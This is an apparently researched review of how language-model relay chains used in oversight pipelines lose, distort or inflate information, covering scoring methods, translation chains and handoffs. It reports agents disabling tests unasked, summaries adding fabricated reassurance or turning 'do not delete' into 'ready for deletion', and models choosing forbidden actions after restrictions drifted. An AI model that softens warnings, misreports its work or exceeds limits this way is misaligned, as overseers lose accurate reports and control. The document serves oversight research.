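> In run 17, at 14:05, the agent disabled the partial-refund test without asking Priya. The other 41 tests passed. The failure is probably unrelated to the new rounding rule. Do not release the code until finance approves.

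A relay rewrites it:

> In run 17, at 2:05 p.m., the agent updated the partial-refund test without asking Priya. The other 41 tests passed. The failure is unrelated to the new rounding rule. The code can go live once finance approves. The agent has told the team.

The original contains eight facts: the run, the time, the disabling of a test, which test it was, the failure to ask Priya, the 41 passes, the probable cause and the release condition. A careful reader would find six of them in the relayed version. That version changes "disabled" to "updated", presents a guess as a finding, and ends with a fabricated sentence.

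| Measure | Score | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim match of eight key phrases | 4 of 8 | The time and the release condition survived in other words |
| Six questions, none on the disabling or the cause | 6 of 6 | Both alterations |
| Eight questions, one per fact | 6 of 8 | The invented sentence |
| Atomic facts in the rewrite that the original supports | 7 of 9 | The vague "updated" counts as supported |
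| A lenient model judge, fact by fact | 8 of 8 | Both alterations, and the invented sentence |

**Verbatim match** is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it can understate or overstate how much information survives. Zeng scored the same messages by verbatim match and by questions. With a strong relay writing short key-value lines, the verbatim score was 8.3 points lower than the question score after six hops, because the model had reworded facts without losing them. With the weak relay, the verbatim score was 3 to 5 points higher for three of the five formats, probably because names and numbers survived but the connections between them did not. For example, a rewrite that wrongly said Priya approved the release and nobody asked finance would still match on "Priya" and "finance".

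**Question-answering recall** tolerates paraphrase. In Zeng's version, a model that sees only the relayed message answers twelve questions, with "unknown" allowed, and a program compares its answers with the truth. Liu used multiple-choice questions with the option "the note does not say", which separates omissions from alterations. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the right questions, and an overseer who already knew to ask, for example, whether the agent had disabled a test would need the summary less.

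**Atomic-fact scoring** starts from the rewrite instead. FActScore, a well-known example, splits a text into short single claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. It detects the invented sentence about telling the team, which recall questions miss. But it doesn't penalise omissions, so a rewrite consisting only of "The other 41 tests passed" would score 100%. Checking the original's facts against the rewrite as well detects omissions.

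**Embedding similarity** turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. A crude version uses simple word counts and can be calculated by hand. With this version, deleting "probably" from the sentence about the failure leaves a similarity of 0.96, while the harmless rewording of the release condition scores only 0.50. Learned embeddings handle synonyms much better, but a single score for the whole text can still barely change when one important word is lost, so lost qualifications need to be measured separately.

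**Judgement by a model** is the most flexible option, since the judge can follow whatever instructions the researcher writes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine it with a reconstruction test in *SumOne*. They hide about half of an agent's history in blocks of roughly 512 tokens and ask a second model to fill the gaps using the summary and the visible text. A judge then scores how much of the hidden text the second model recovered and how much of its reconstruction is correct. This is a practical stand-in for mutual information, which is hard to calculate for long texts. But every hidden block has equal weight, so a routine file listing counts as much as an edit that disabled a test. A capable second model can also guess routine steps without help from the summary.

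The instructions given to the relaying agents also affect the retention score. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may inflate retention, and compares that wording with a plain request to pass the message on. It also treats the chain as the unit of measurement because each message depends on the one before it, so a hundred chains of fifteen hops count as 100 measurements rather than 1,500.

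### Errors in the grader

Suppose a researcher compares a weak relay model with a strong one and has each grade its own chain. The weak model preserves 90% of the facts but, as a grader, recognises only 80% of those, so its measured retention is 72%. The strong model preserves 95% and recognises 98% of those, so its measured retention is 93%. Self-grading therefore widens the gap between them from five points to 21.

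Zeng calls this "grader–relay conflation" and avoids it by using one strong model to grade every chain. Even a fixed grader makes reading mistakes, which look like loss at the first encoding. Grading the original too, as hop zero, corrects for this. Zeng checked the original briefs only by verbatim match, and so treats the first-hop losses as upper bounds. The grader was also the same model as the strong relay, so it may have favoured its own style. The verbatim scores partly address this concern because they show the same large gap between strong and weak relays without relying on a model's judgement.

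A judge that is more lenient than a human causes a different error. Let R be the true retention, and suppose the judge accepts a share f of the lost facts as close enough. The measured retention is then R + f(1 − R). With f = 0.4, a true retention of 0.95 after one hop is measured as 0.97, and 0.735 after six hops is measured as 0.84. The overstatement grows as more facts are lost, from 2 points after one hop to nearly 11 after six.

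A judge's instructions can make it too lenient. Tran and Kiela used a judge that accepted an answer if the correct one was "semantically present". That is sensible for trivia questions, but a similar rule for incident notes could lead a judge to accept "updated" where the original note said "disabled".

Human labels on a sample of facts can correct the error by providing estimates of f and of g, the share of surviving facts that the judge wrongly rejects. The corrected retention is (M − f)/(1 − f − g), where M is the measured retention. The sample should include late hops, because a judge may accept small changes in wording more readily than badly garbled text.

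Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both may be lenient in the same way. Liu's two graders agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgements, and the main grader was right in all ten of the disagreements sampled. Neither result rules out shared errors. But Liu also had each agent's game score, which a program calculated without reading the notes.

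## Experiments that pass text through chains of language models

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last player often announces something different from the original. Psychologists turned the game into an experiment called the transmission chain, which Perez, Kovač and colleagues trace to Bartlett's work in 1932 in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). Chains of people don't always do badly. Liu modelled the chains of game-playing agents on a 2021 study in which eight people took turns at an unfamiliar video game, each leaving a message for the next player. Those chains improved at about the same rate as single players with unlimited lives.

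Experiments with chains of language models have given very different results. One model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in a message over six hops. In another experiment, after models repeatedly translated news stories, the originals supported only about 5% of the claims in the final texts. Most of the difference comes from how strong the models were and what tasks researchers gave them.

### Repeated translation

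Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the new English text a FActScore, the share of its claims that the original supported.

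The score fell much faster through some languages than others. When Llama translated news, the average slope of the score was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful for comparing languages, but they can't be the loss per round, because 100 rounds at −0.018 would push the score below zero. With Llama, German and Dutch did about as little damage as French, while Vietnamese and Chinese fell between French and Thai. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less text in some of these languages during training.

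Llama repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car was getting $50,000 in compensation after a collision and an explosion. The number 50,000 appears in every version printed in the paper, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout. A program that checked only whether the numbers matched would have missed these errors.

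The worst result came from chains that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in a random order before returning to English, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step. They scored 0.054 after ten rounds of five translations each. A simpler chain through French and Thai scored 0.063 after ten rounds of three translations each. Both scores were already close to the 0.04 that the chains reached by round 100, so it is hard to tell from them which chain did more damage per translation.

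Adding a stronger model to a chain helped only a little. When Llama and Mistral shared the translation through Thai, the slope was −0.035, far closer to Mistral's result than to Llama's. A weak model can lose facts that a stronger one later in the chain cannot recover.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether a lower temperature or a stricter prompt would reduce the distortion in 30 news articles. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1.0 it kept falling. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more of the original than a simple request to translate.

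Accuracy also declined steadily without translation. In a further test on 30 articles, the models had to rephrase English text while preserving its full meaning, and the decline showed no clear sign of levelling off by round 100.

In practice, people don't translate incident reports through Thai 100 times, and the researchers did not test models larger than nine billion parameters. The results are more relevant to a developer who uses a small, cheap model to summarise material it handles poorly, such as logs in an unfamiliar language. Testing the model on ordinary English might give that developer false confidence.

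### Changes in tone, difficulty and length

Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, starting from 20 human-written texts. Depending on the task, the model at each step had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each model ran 100 chains per task. Software scored the text after each step for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not for factual accuracy.

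To find out where the texts were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads towards a fixed value, I/(1 − s), called an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.30 and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58, so most of the difference between them disappears.

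Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and scores converged very quickly on a narrow peak around zero. Positivity changed much less when models only rephrased the text. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Difficulty barely changed after one rewrite but changed dramatically after many, so testing only one rewrite would have missed this change.

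The pull towards the attractor also depended on the task. It was strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. Raising the temperature strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuation, perhaps because continuation already allowed so much freedom.

The drift in toxicity makes harmful content harder to find. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an abusive email threatening to ruin the business unless it pays by Friday, and a model summarises this as "the agent sent a firm payment reminder." A filter for abusive language would flag the email but not the summary. A low toxicity score at the end of a long chain is also weak evidence about the original, because most texts end up with a low score whatever they first contained. The filter therefore needs to run on the original log.

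However, the toxicity score measures rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, so the study does not show that information about harm disappears at the same rate. For example, the sentence "The agent threatened a supplier" is polite but preserves the most important fact. A toxicity filter would probably miss that fact even though a human reader would notice it.

Perez and colleagues also found that one rewrite can give a misleading comparison between models. When the models took inspiration from earlier texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. All six models are now old. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than several of the others, so these effects may differ in size in current models.

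### Relaying twelve known facts

Zeng gave models a task closer to passing on an incident report. Each message was a brief on a software migration, an incident response or a logistics task, with twelve facts such as who owned a ticket, how many days remained and which actions were forbidden. Software generated the facts from invented values, so a model couldn't fill gaps from general knowledge. At each of six hops, a model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief in the same format.

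The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash, which Zeng used in June 2026. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. The table below shows how one invented fact might look in each of the five formats. The retention figures are based on questions about the facts and cover only the 50 briefs that both models relayed.

| Format | Example | Strong relay: retention after six hops | Weak relay: points lost between hops 1 and 6 |
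|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Priya has to approve the release | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Prose with an instruction to convey every fact precisely | Priya must approve the release | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON with six fixed keys | "constraints": "Priya must approve the release" | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | release / needs approval from / Priya | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | release_approver: Priya | 97.7% | 14.2 |

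Across all 100 briefs, the strong relay retained at least 97.3% in every format. Most of the small loss occurred when it first put the brief into the required format. A second strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, showed a similar pattern, but Zeng's budget ran out near the end of the test.

Zeng also checked whether a relay makes more mistakes when it has other work to do. Before reissuing each brief, the strong model had to say which item was most urgent and why. It wrote 24% to 53% more text, but any effect on retention was within 1.8 points. Zeng did not repeat this test with the weak relay, where extra work might do more harm.

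The weak relay's final retention ranged from 61.2% for triples to 81.7% for the carefully instructed prose. Almost all of its JSON was still valid, so a developer who only checked that each message had the right fields would miss most of the loss.

JSON lost the least after the first hop, even though the weak model lost many facts when converting the brief into JSON. Of the facts that were correct after the first hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats. Key-value lines began with a similar loss but then lost three times as much as JSON over the remaining hops, so JSON's advantage is unlikely to come just from losing the difficult facts early. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of keys gives each fact a stable place. But JSON is also common in training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

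The comparison between the relays has a similar limitation. The relays differ in developer, numerical precision and the software that runs them, as well as in size. The comparison therefore shows that one cheap relay was much worse than one strong relay, but not how large a model has to be to relay text safely.

### Why structured messages preserve errors

People sometimes recommend structured messages because they prevent information from drifting. Zeng tested whether such messages also help repair mistakes. In the weak relay's chains, software replaced the name of a task's owner with another plausible name after the third hop. Each chain then split into two branches, one continuing from the correct message and the other from the altered one, so the name was the only difference between them at the split.

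The wrong name was still in the message three hops later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. It survived in 97% of the JSON chains and in all the chains of carefully instructed prose. In the unaltered branches, the correct name survived in 86% to 100% of chains. Key-value lines lost the wrong name most often, but only because they lost more information of every kind.

This is expected of a relay whose job is to copy. If a ticket's owner field says Hassan when the owner is really Felix, the relay can't detect the error from the field alone, because Hassan is a valid name in the right place. Changing the name would help only if the relay happened to pick Felix. A fixed format can ensure that a message has an owner field, but not that the name in it is correct.

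Correcting an error requires redundancy, meaning other information that conflicts with the error. For example, a log might show that an agent ran 42 tests, of which 41 passed and one was skipped. If a relay changes 41 to 31, the numbers no longer add up, and a reader or program could detect the problem. Nothing else in the brief would conflict with a wrong owner's name, so Zeng did not test whether structured messages help a relay correct errors that do conflict with other information in the brief.

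The false name had little visible effect on the other eleven facts. Zeng's upper bounds on the additional loss ranged from zero points for JSON to 13 points for free prose. But an owner's name is a fairly isolated fact, and a wrong date might do more damage if a relay used it to work out other deadlines.

An overseer can mistake a neat record for a verified one. If the first summary of a run contains the false claim that finance approved a release, later relays may copy it perfectly, and five identical copies are no better evidence than one. Zeng injected errors only into the weak relay's chains, but a stronger copier would presumably preserve them at least as well.

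### A collapse over five stages

Accuracy can fall much further than in Zeng's relay, even with more capable models. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The model was right 90.7% of the time when it answered alone.

The researchers then split the work among several agents in a chain. They told the first agent to analyse the question without answering it, and later agents never saw the question. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. Each question had four options, so the longest chain did no better than guessing. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini fell similarly, from 89.9% alone to 37.0% with three agents.

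Most of the drop happened at the first hand-off, which accounts for 49.5 of the 68.2 points lost, although Zeng cites it as a collapse over five stages. Adding a third agent did no further harm. The more likely explanation for this pattern is that the first agent's analysis often left out something essential, not that each agent lost a little information. If that analysis didn't repeat the four options, for example, later agents might not know which letter to choose even if they understood the subject.

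The chain preserved more information when agents passed on a probability for each of the four answers instead of prose. On 50 questions, it scored 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. The four numbers are much shorter than a written analysis, but they contain what the last agent needs. Ao and colleagues conclude that a long chain isn't necessarily worse than a short one, because the result depends on whether each stage preserves the information relevant to the decision.

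### Is a weak relay or a change of content necessary?

Zeng explains the conflicting results by saying that a chain collapses only if its relays are weak or have to transform the content. At first sight, the experiments fit this explanation.

| Chain | Relay | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, DeepSeek | Strong | Reissue everything | At least 97.3% of facts after six hops |
| Zeng, Qwen | Weak | Reissue everything | 61.2% to 81.7% of facts after six hops |
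| Mohamed and colleagues, four bridge languages | Weak | Translate everything | About 5% of claims supported after 50 translations |
| Ao and colleagues, five agents | Fairly strong | Analyse without answering | Accuracy down from 90.7% to 22.5% |

But these chains also differ in their material, length and scoring. Zeng varied the strength of the relay model but not its job. Even when the model had to judge which item was most urgent, software deleted that analysis before sending the brief on. A proper test of the explanation would keep the model the same and change only what it has to pass on.

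In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 21 open-weight models of one to 24 billion parameters solve maths problems in three or four stages. Each stage normally saw only the output of the previous one. In a second version, every stage could also see the original problem. The researchers call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

One kind of pipeline began by condensing the problem to its numerical quantities and the question, while the other restated the problem in prose, which preserved more of it. Averaged over the main tests, the condensing pipelines lost 15.2 points and the restating pipelines lost 3.9. For example, if a problem says that Tom has 14 tickets and Priya has three times as many, a list containing "14" and "3" omits whose tickets to multiply.

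The condensing stages wrote lists and the preserving stages wrote prose, so these averages mix the effects of content and form. Bu and colleagues therefore varied the two separately. For gemma-3-12B on the harder set of problems, the tax was 36.5 points when the first stage wrote a condensed list. Telling the first stage to include "every relationship stated between them" reduced the tax to 7.0 points, even though the output was still a list. The same instruction helped all nine models tested on that set.

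The extra length of the prompt doesn't explain why seeing the original helped. The researchers checked this on the set where it was easier to test. They replaced almost every word of the problem with blanks while keeping its layout, and this placebo recovered nothing.

Newer models had the same difficulty, though their average loss was smaller. Gemma-4-12B could solve 86.5% of the harder problems in a single call, but it lost 37.0 points when later stages of a pipeline could not see the problem. The three newest models lost an average of 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older ones. In Liu's game-playing chains, even the frontier model gpt-6-astra lost points on the selected games when it relied on short notes.

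Zeng's explanation therefore holds up fairly well, but the word "transform" is too broad. A model that restates a maths problem in its own words transforms it but may lose very little. The damage occurs when a stage discards something that a later stage needs. Weak relays don't always cause a collapse either, since the losses through French were small.

Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than missing information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models can have difficulty using even complete messages. Bu and colleagues' largest tax shows the same problem. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the harder problems in a single call, 55.5% when the work was split into stages and later stages could see the original problem, and 15.0% when they couldn't. Dividing the work apparently reduced accuracy even when every stage had the full problem.

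### Asking for accuracy

The wording of the request might matter as well as the task itself. *The PIMMUR Principles* tests this by repeating a 2025 telephone-game experiment with 15 agents. The researchers ran the chain with the original request to relay the message "as accurately as possible", without that request, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. They used embedding similarity to compare each version of the message with the original.

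Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. The difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but that p-value is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to show that the two are the same.

The experiment used an earlier generation of models. Current models may relay a message carefully without being asked, as Zeng's results suggest. The strong relay retained 99.8% of the facts in free prose with no special demand for precision, although the prompt did ask for the complete brief. The weak relay lost 21.8 points between the first and sixth hops in free prose, and 14.5 when instructed to be precise. Asking for accuracy is an easy remedy that probably helps weak models most.

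Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from hundreds of published simulations of social behaviour, and the models identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases overall and 73.1% of cases for experiments on the spread of information. In a pilot with older models and fewer papers, the overall figure was 50.8%. A model that recognises a telephone game might copy more carefully than it would in routine work, so developers should also measure retention in the pipelines they use.

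### Relays in present oversight pipelines

Oversight pipelines usually have fewer hops than these experiments, but they condense the text far more. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which a Collector reads the original text and writes a report, an Evaluator assesses the report, and a Decider assigns a label after reading only the assessment. In the online shop, the same arrangement might summarise a coding run, rate its risk and decide whether to alert a person. If the first summary leaves out the disabled test, the pipeline may fail to raise an alert even if the other two models make no mistakes.

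Zeng's strong result applies best to forwarding short messages, such as an alert with a run number, an action and a time. It does not show that a model can reduce a novel-length transcript to a paragraph without losing an important detail. Zeng's briefs took about 140 to 190 tokens to restate, every fact in them mattered, and the prompt asked for all of them. A transcript contains thousands of routine details, and the model has to decide which few to include.

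An incident report might go through two or three rewrites before it reaches a manager, so what the first writer omits matters more than where the text would settle after 50 rewrites. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which studied news, scientific claims, political arguments and emotional expression in chains of models, lists legal testimony and medical advice among the kinds of text that still need testing. Incident reports, like these, are sensitive to small changes in wording.

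Developers have an incentive to use small models for cheap, repetitive work, so these models remain a practical concern. Zeng recommends choosing a message format that suits the weakest relay. For a short chain, the recommended format is prose with an instruction to preserve every fact. With the strong relay, this format retained everything in 143 tokens per message, while JSON needed 194 tokens and far more hidden reasoning. For a long chain of weak relays, fixed JSON fields may be better. Zeng also suggests having a strong model write the first structured message and cheaper models pass it on, but has not tested this combination.

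Developers can also choose which stage sees the original again. Bu and colleagues compared the options in pipelines with one condensing step in the middle. Showing the problem to the stage after the condensing step worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both sets of problems. On the harder set, showing it to the earlier stage was slightly worse than not showing it again at all. For the shop, this suggests giving the transcript to the model that rates the risk, not just to the one that writes the summary.

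When Bu and colleagues showed the stages only half of the original problem, accuracy hardly improved. Half a transcript might be more useful than half a short maths problem, which has few words that can be left out. Still, the result suggests that a reader who sees half of a transcript may recover less than half of what the summary lost.

A later version of Ao and colleagues' paper, dated October 2026, compares rereading a report with returning to its source. A model planned eight sets of service appointments from short reports and got five right. So did a reviewer that saw the same reports and the proposed plan. The researchers calculated that both had made the best possible use of the reports. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 additional records per case.

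## Changes in certainty and in the force of warnings

Checks that count how many of the original facts remain can miss a guess restated as a finding, or an order restated as advice. Several experiments measure how often models make these changes.

### A warning rewritten three times

In this invented example, an engineer at the online shop warns colleagues about a new backup script. Three models then rewrite the message in turn, each seeing only the previous version.

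| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The new backup script may be skipping the orders table. I saw this in two of five runs, and the test machine could be to blame. Do not delete the old backups until Priya has restored the orders table from a new one. If the disk fills up, rent more space. |
| Rewrite 1 | The new backup script appears to skip the orders table. This happened in two of five runs, possibly because of the test machine. Keep the old backups until Priya has restored the orders table from a new one. If space runs short, rent more. |
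| Rewrite 2 | In two of five runs on the test machine, the new backup script skipped the orders table. Priya should restore that table from a new backup before the team deletes the old ones. Renting more space is an option. |
| Rewrite 3 | Tests show that the new backup script skips the orders table, with two failures in five runs on the test machine. The old backups are ready for deletion, and we recommend that Priya restores the orders table from a new one. Renting more space is an option. |

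Every version mentions the script, the orders table, the two runs in five, the test machine, the old backups, Priya's restore and the extra space, so a program checking for those seven items would pass every rewrite. But the engineer wasn't sure that the script was at fault, and the last version presents this as established. It also describes the test machine as the place where the tests ran, instead of as a possible cause. "Do not delete" has become "ready for deletion", and Priya's check has become a recommendation.

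If the test machine caused the problem, the team will now repair a working script, but if the script caused it, they may delete the only complete copy of the shop's orders.

Extra certainty can make a message more alarming or more reassuring. Here it makes the fault sound more serious, but dropping "probably" from "the old backups are probably redundant" would make deletion sound safe.

### Measuring how certain a text sounds

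Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers also count rises and falls separately. It measures how sure a text sounds, not whether its claims are true.

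Scoring the certainty of each text separately works badly. An older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore showed GPT-5.4-mini both texts, without saying which was the original, and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. The model answered on a five-point scale and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted a tie. If the answers differed only in strength, they used the weaker one.

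To validate the judge model, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. They didn't agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model's rank correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average participant. So it is a fair stand-in for a group of readers, although individual readers often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds.

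In an earlier test with a different prompt, the judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so the lowest distortion rates in the study could be mostly false alarms.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The percentages below are the shares of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

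| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Rises per fall (science / radiology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
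| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

In both fields, three of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Only Llama clearly lowered certainty more often than it raised it, and only in radiology.

Most of the changes behind the headline figure of 75% were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the changes that the judge rated as clear, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Journalists' versions of the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9% on the main measure, well below that of any model, but this comparison is rough because the journalists worked under different conditions.

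In another test, each model paraphrased a text and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, for five rewrites in total. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but certainty in radiology sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the radiology examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share in which it lowered certainty stayed roughly flat. In one chain, a report that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed to say they "may be present" and then "are present".

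The radiology sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more of them to remove. But the two fields also differ in other ways, and the researchers don't treat the difference in markers as the cause.

Larger models did somewhat better at news rewriting but not reliably at medical paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news sentences and 27.4% of the radiology ones. Models changed certainty less often when they rewrote or summarised whole documents, affecting 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. People haven't validated the judge for whole documents, so these figures are less reliable.

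Telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty only partly reduced distortion, from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Rises and falls in certainty became about equally common. That removes the bias across a large collection of rewrites, but an overseer who reads only one can still be misled about how certain the original was.

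Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, increased distortion in the scientific tasks by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty. Mohamed and colleagues, however, had found that facts survived repeated translation better at a temperature near zero. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to preserve names and numbers may therefore lose more of the hedges.

### Why similarity scores stay high

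These changes barely affect embedding similarity. Belem and colleagues found that it stayed high through all five rewrites, in both news rewriting and paraphrasing. The scientific findings averaged 29 words, and a hedge is often only one of them, so the other words largely determine the score.

In a controlled test, researchers had models make small edits to scientific sentences solely to raise or lower their certainty. The typical edit changed two to four words, and the median similarity between the original and edited sentences was close to 1. A developer who uses a similarity threshold to approve summaries would therefore accept most of these edits.

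Shortening explains only some of the extra certainty. Hedges take up words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain, but several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. For example, a model can replace "provide evidence that" with "have discovered that" without using fewer words.

### Twelve rounds of translation

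Repeated translation pushes certainty in the same direction. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, translated each of 600 BBC News articles into another language and back 12 times. It covers 17 configurations, which vary the intermediate language, the translation model and the arrangement of the chain.

Hedges became less common over the rounds. Factive markers, which present what follows as true ("revealed that"), became more common, and so did evidential markers, which point to the basis for a claim ("reportedly"). The fall in hedges and the rise in factive markers agree with Belem and colleagues' main result, though this study counts types of words and theirs compares how confident whole sentences sound.

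The rise in evidential markers is harder to interpret, because a word like "reportedly" ought to make a reader more careful. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that it often doesn't when the reader is a model. Five models had to grant or refuse a user's access requests based on a stored note about the user's role. When the note wrongly stated as a fact that the user was an administrator, all five wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. When it said "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. Replacing "may" with "reportedly" could therefore make a claim seem more certain to a model, even though both words signal caution.

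The translated articles also became more formal, with fewer active verbs and more nouns made from verbs. Passive sentences that used "by" to name the person responsible became disproportionately rare. In an incident report, the equivalent change would turn "the agent disabled the test" into "the disabling of the test", which leaves out who did it.

### When a prohibition becomes a caveat

Prohibitions tend to lose force as agents hand work to one another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this "constraint drift". A rule still appears in a prompt or summary, but it no longer governs the action that matters. In their example, an instruction not to delete files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

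Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in 1,296 runs of invented office tasks. Each task included an action that was off limits until someone resolved a problem, such as sending out a document that still needed security approval. The runs had three stages:

1. A model with the full record identified the restriction, correctly in every run.
2. A model wrote a handoff note.
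3. A separate model call chose an action after reading the note, without seeing the full policy.

The researchers compared several kinds of handoff.

| Handoff | What happened in the note | Restriction weakened or dropped | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy (control) | The researchers supplied the restriction unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several steps | Successive summaries shortened the record | 97.2% | 31.9% |
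| Ownership deferral | The next agent had to sort out the missing approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated comments described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | The plan came before the restriction | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | A similar earlier case stood in for approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression with a preserving format | Summaries kept a structure designed to hold the restriction | 27.8% | 0% |

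In one run, the note described the missing security approval as "a formality". The next model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Compression damaged the most notes, but ownership deferral led to forbidden actions about twice as often. Perhaps a note that defers responsibility for a problem reads more like permission than one that only omits information.

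These percentages show how a workflow can fail, but they don't measure how often real ones do, because the researchers deliberately introduced the deadlines, reassurances and precedents. They also told the model that chose the action to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of its runs.

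A separate test of compression relied less on outside pressure. A light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of 48 runs and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff, with two simulated hops, weakened it in every run and led to the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. Only the two heavier kinds of compression added a consensus in favour of delivery. However, the model wrote the intermediate steps within a single reply, so the test did not use a chain of separate relays.

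Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, running each note through two models. Without a remedy, the models chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. One remedy restored the instruction to stop, the condition for proceeding, the person who could approve it and a safe alternative, and the rate fell to zero. The other left the notes unchanged but told the models to check for visible authorisation, and the rate fell to 1.6%.

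An overseer who looked only at the final actions would see little difference between the remedies. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged after the second remedy, and any later agent or auditor who relied on them would be misled.

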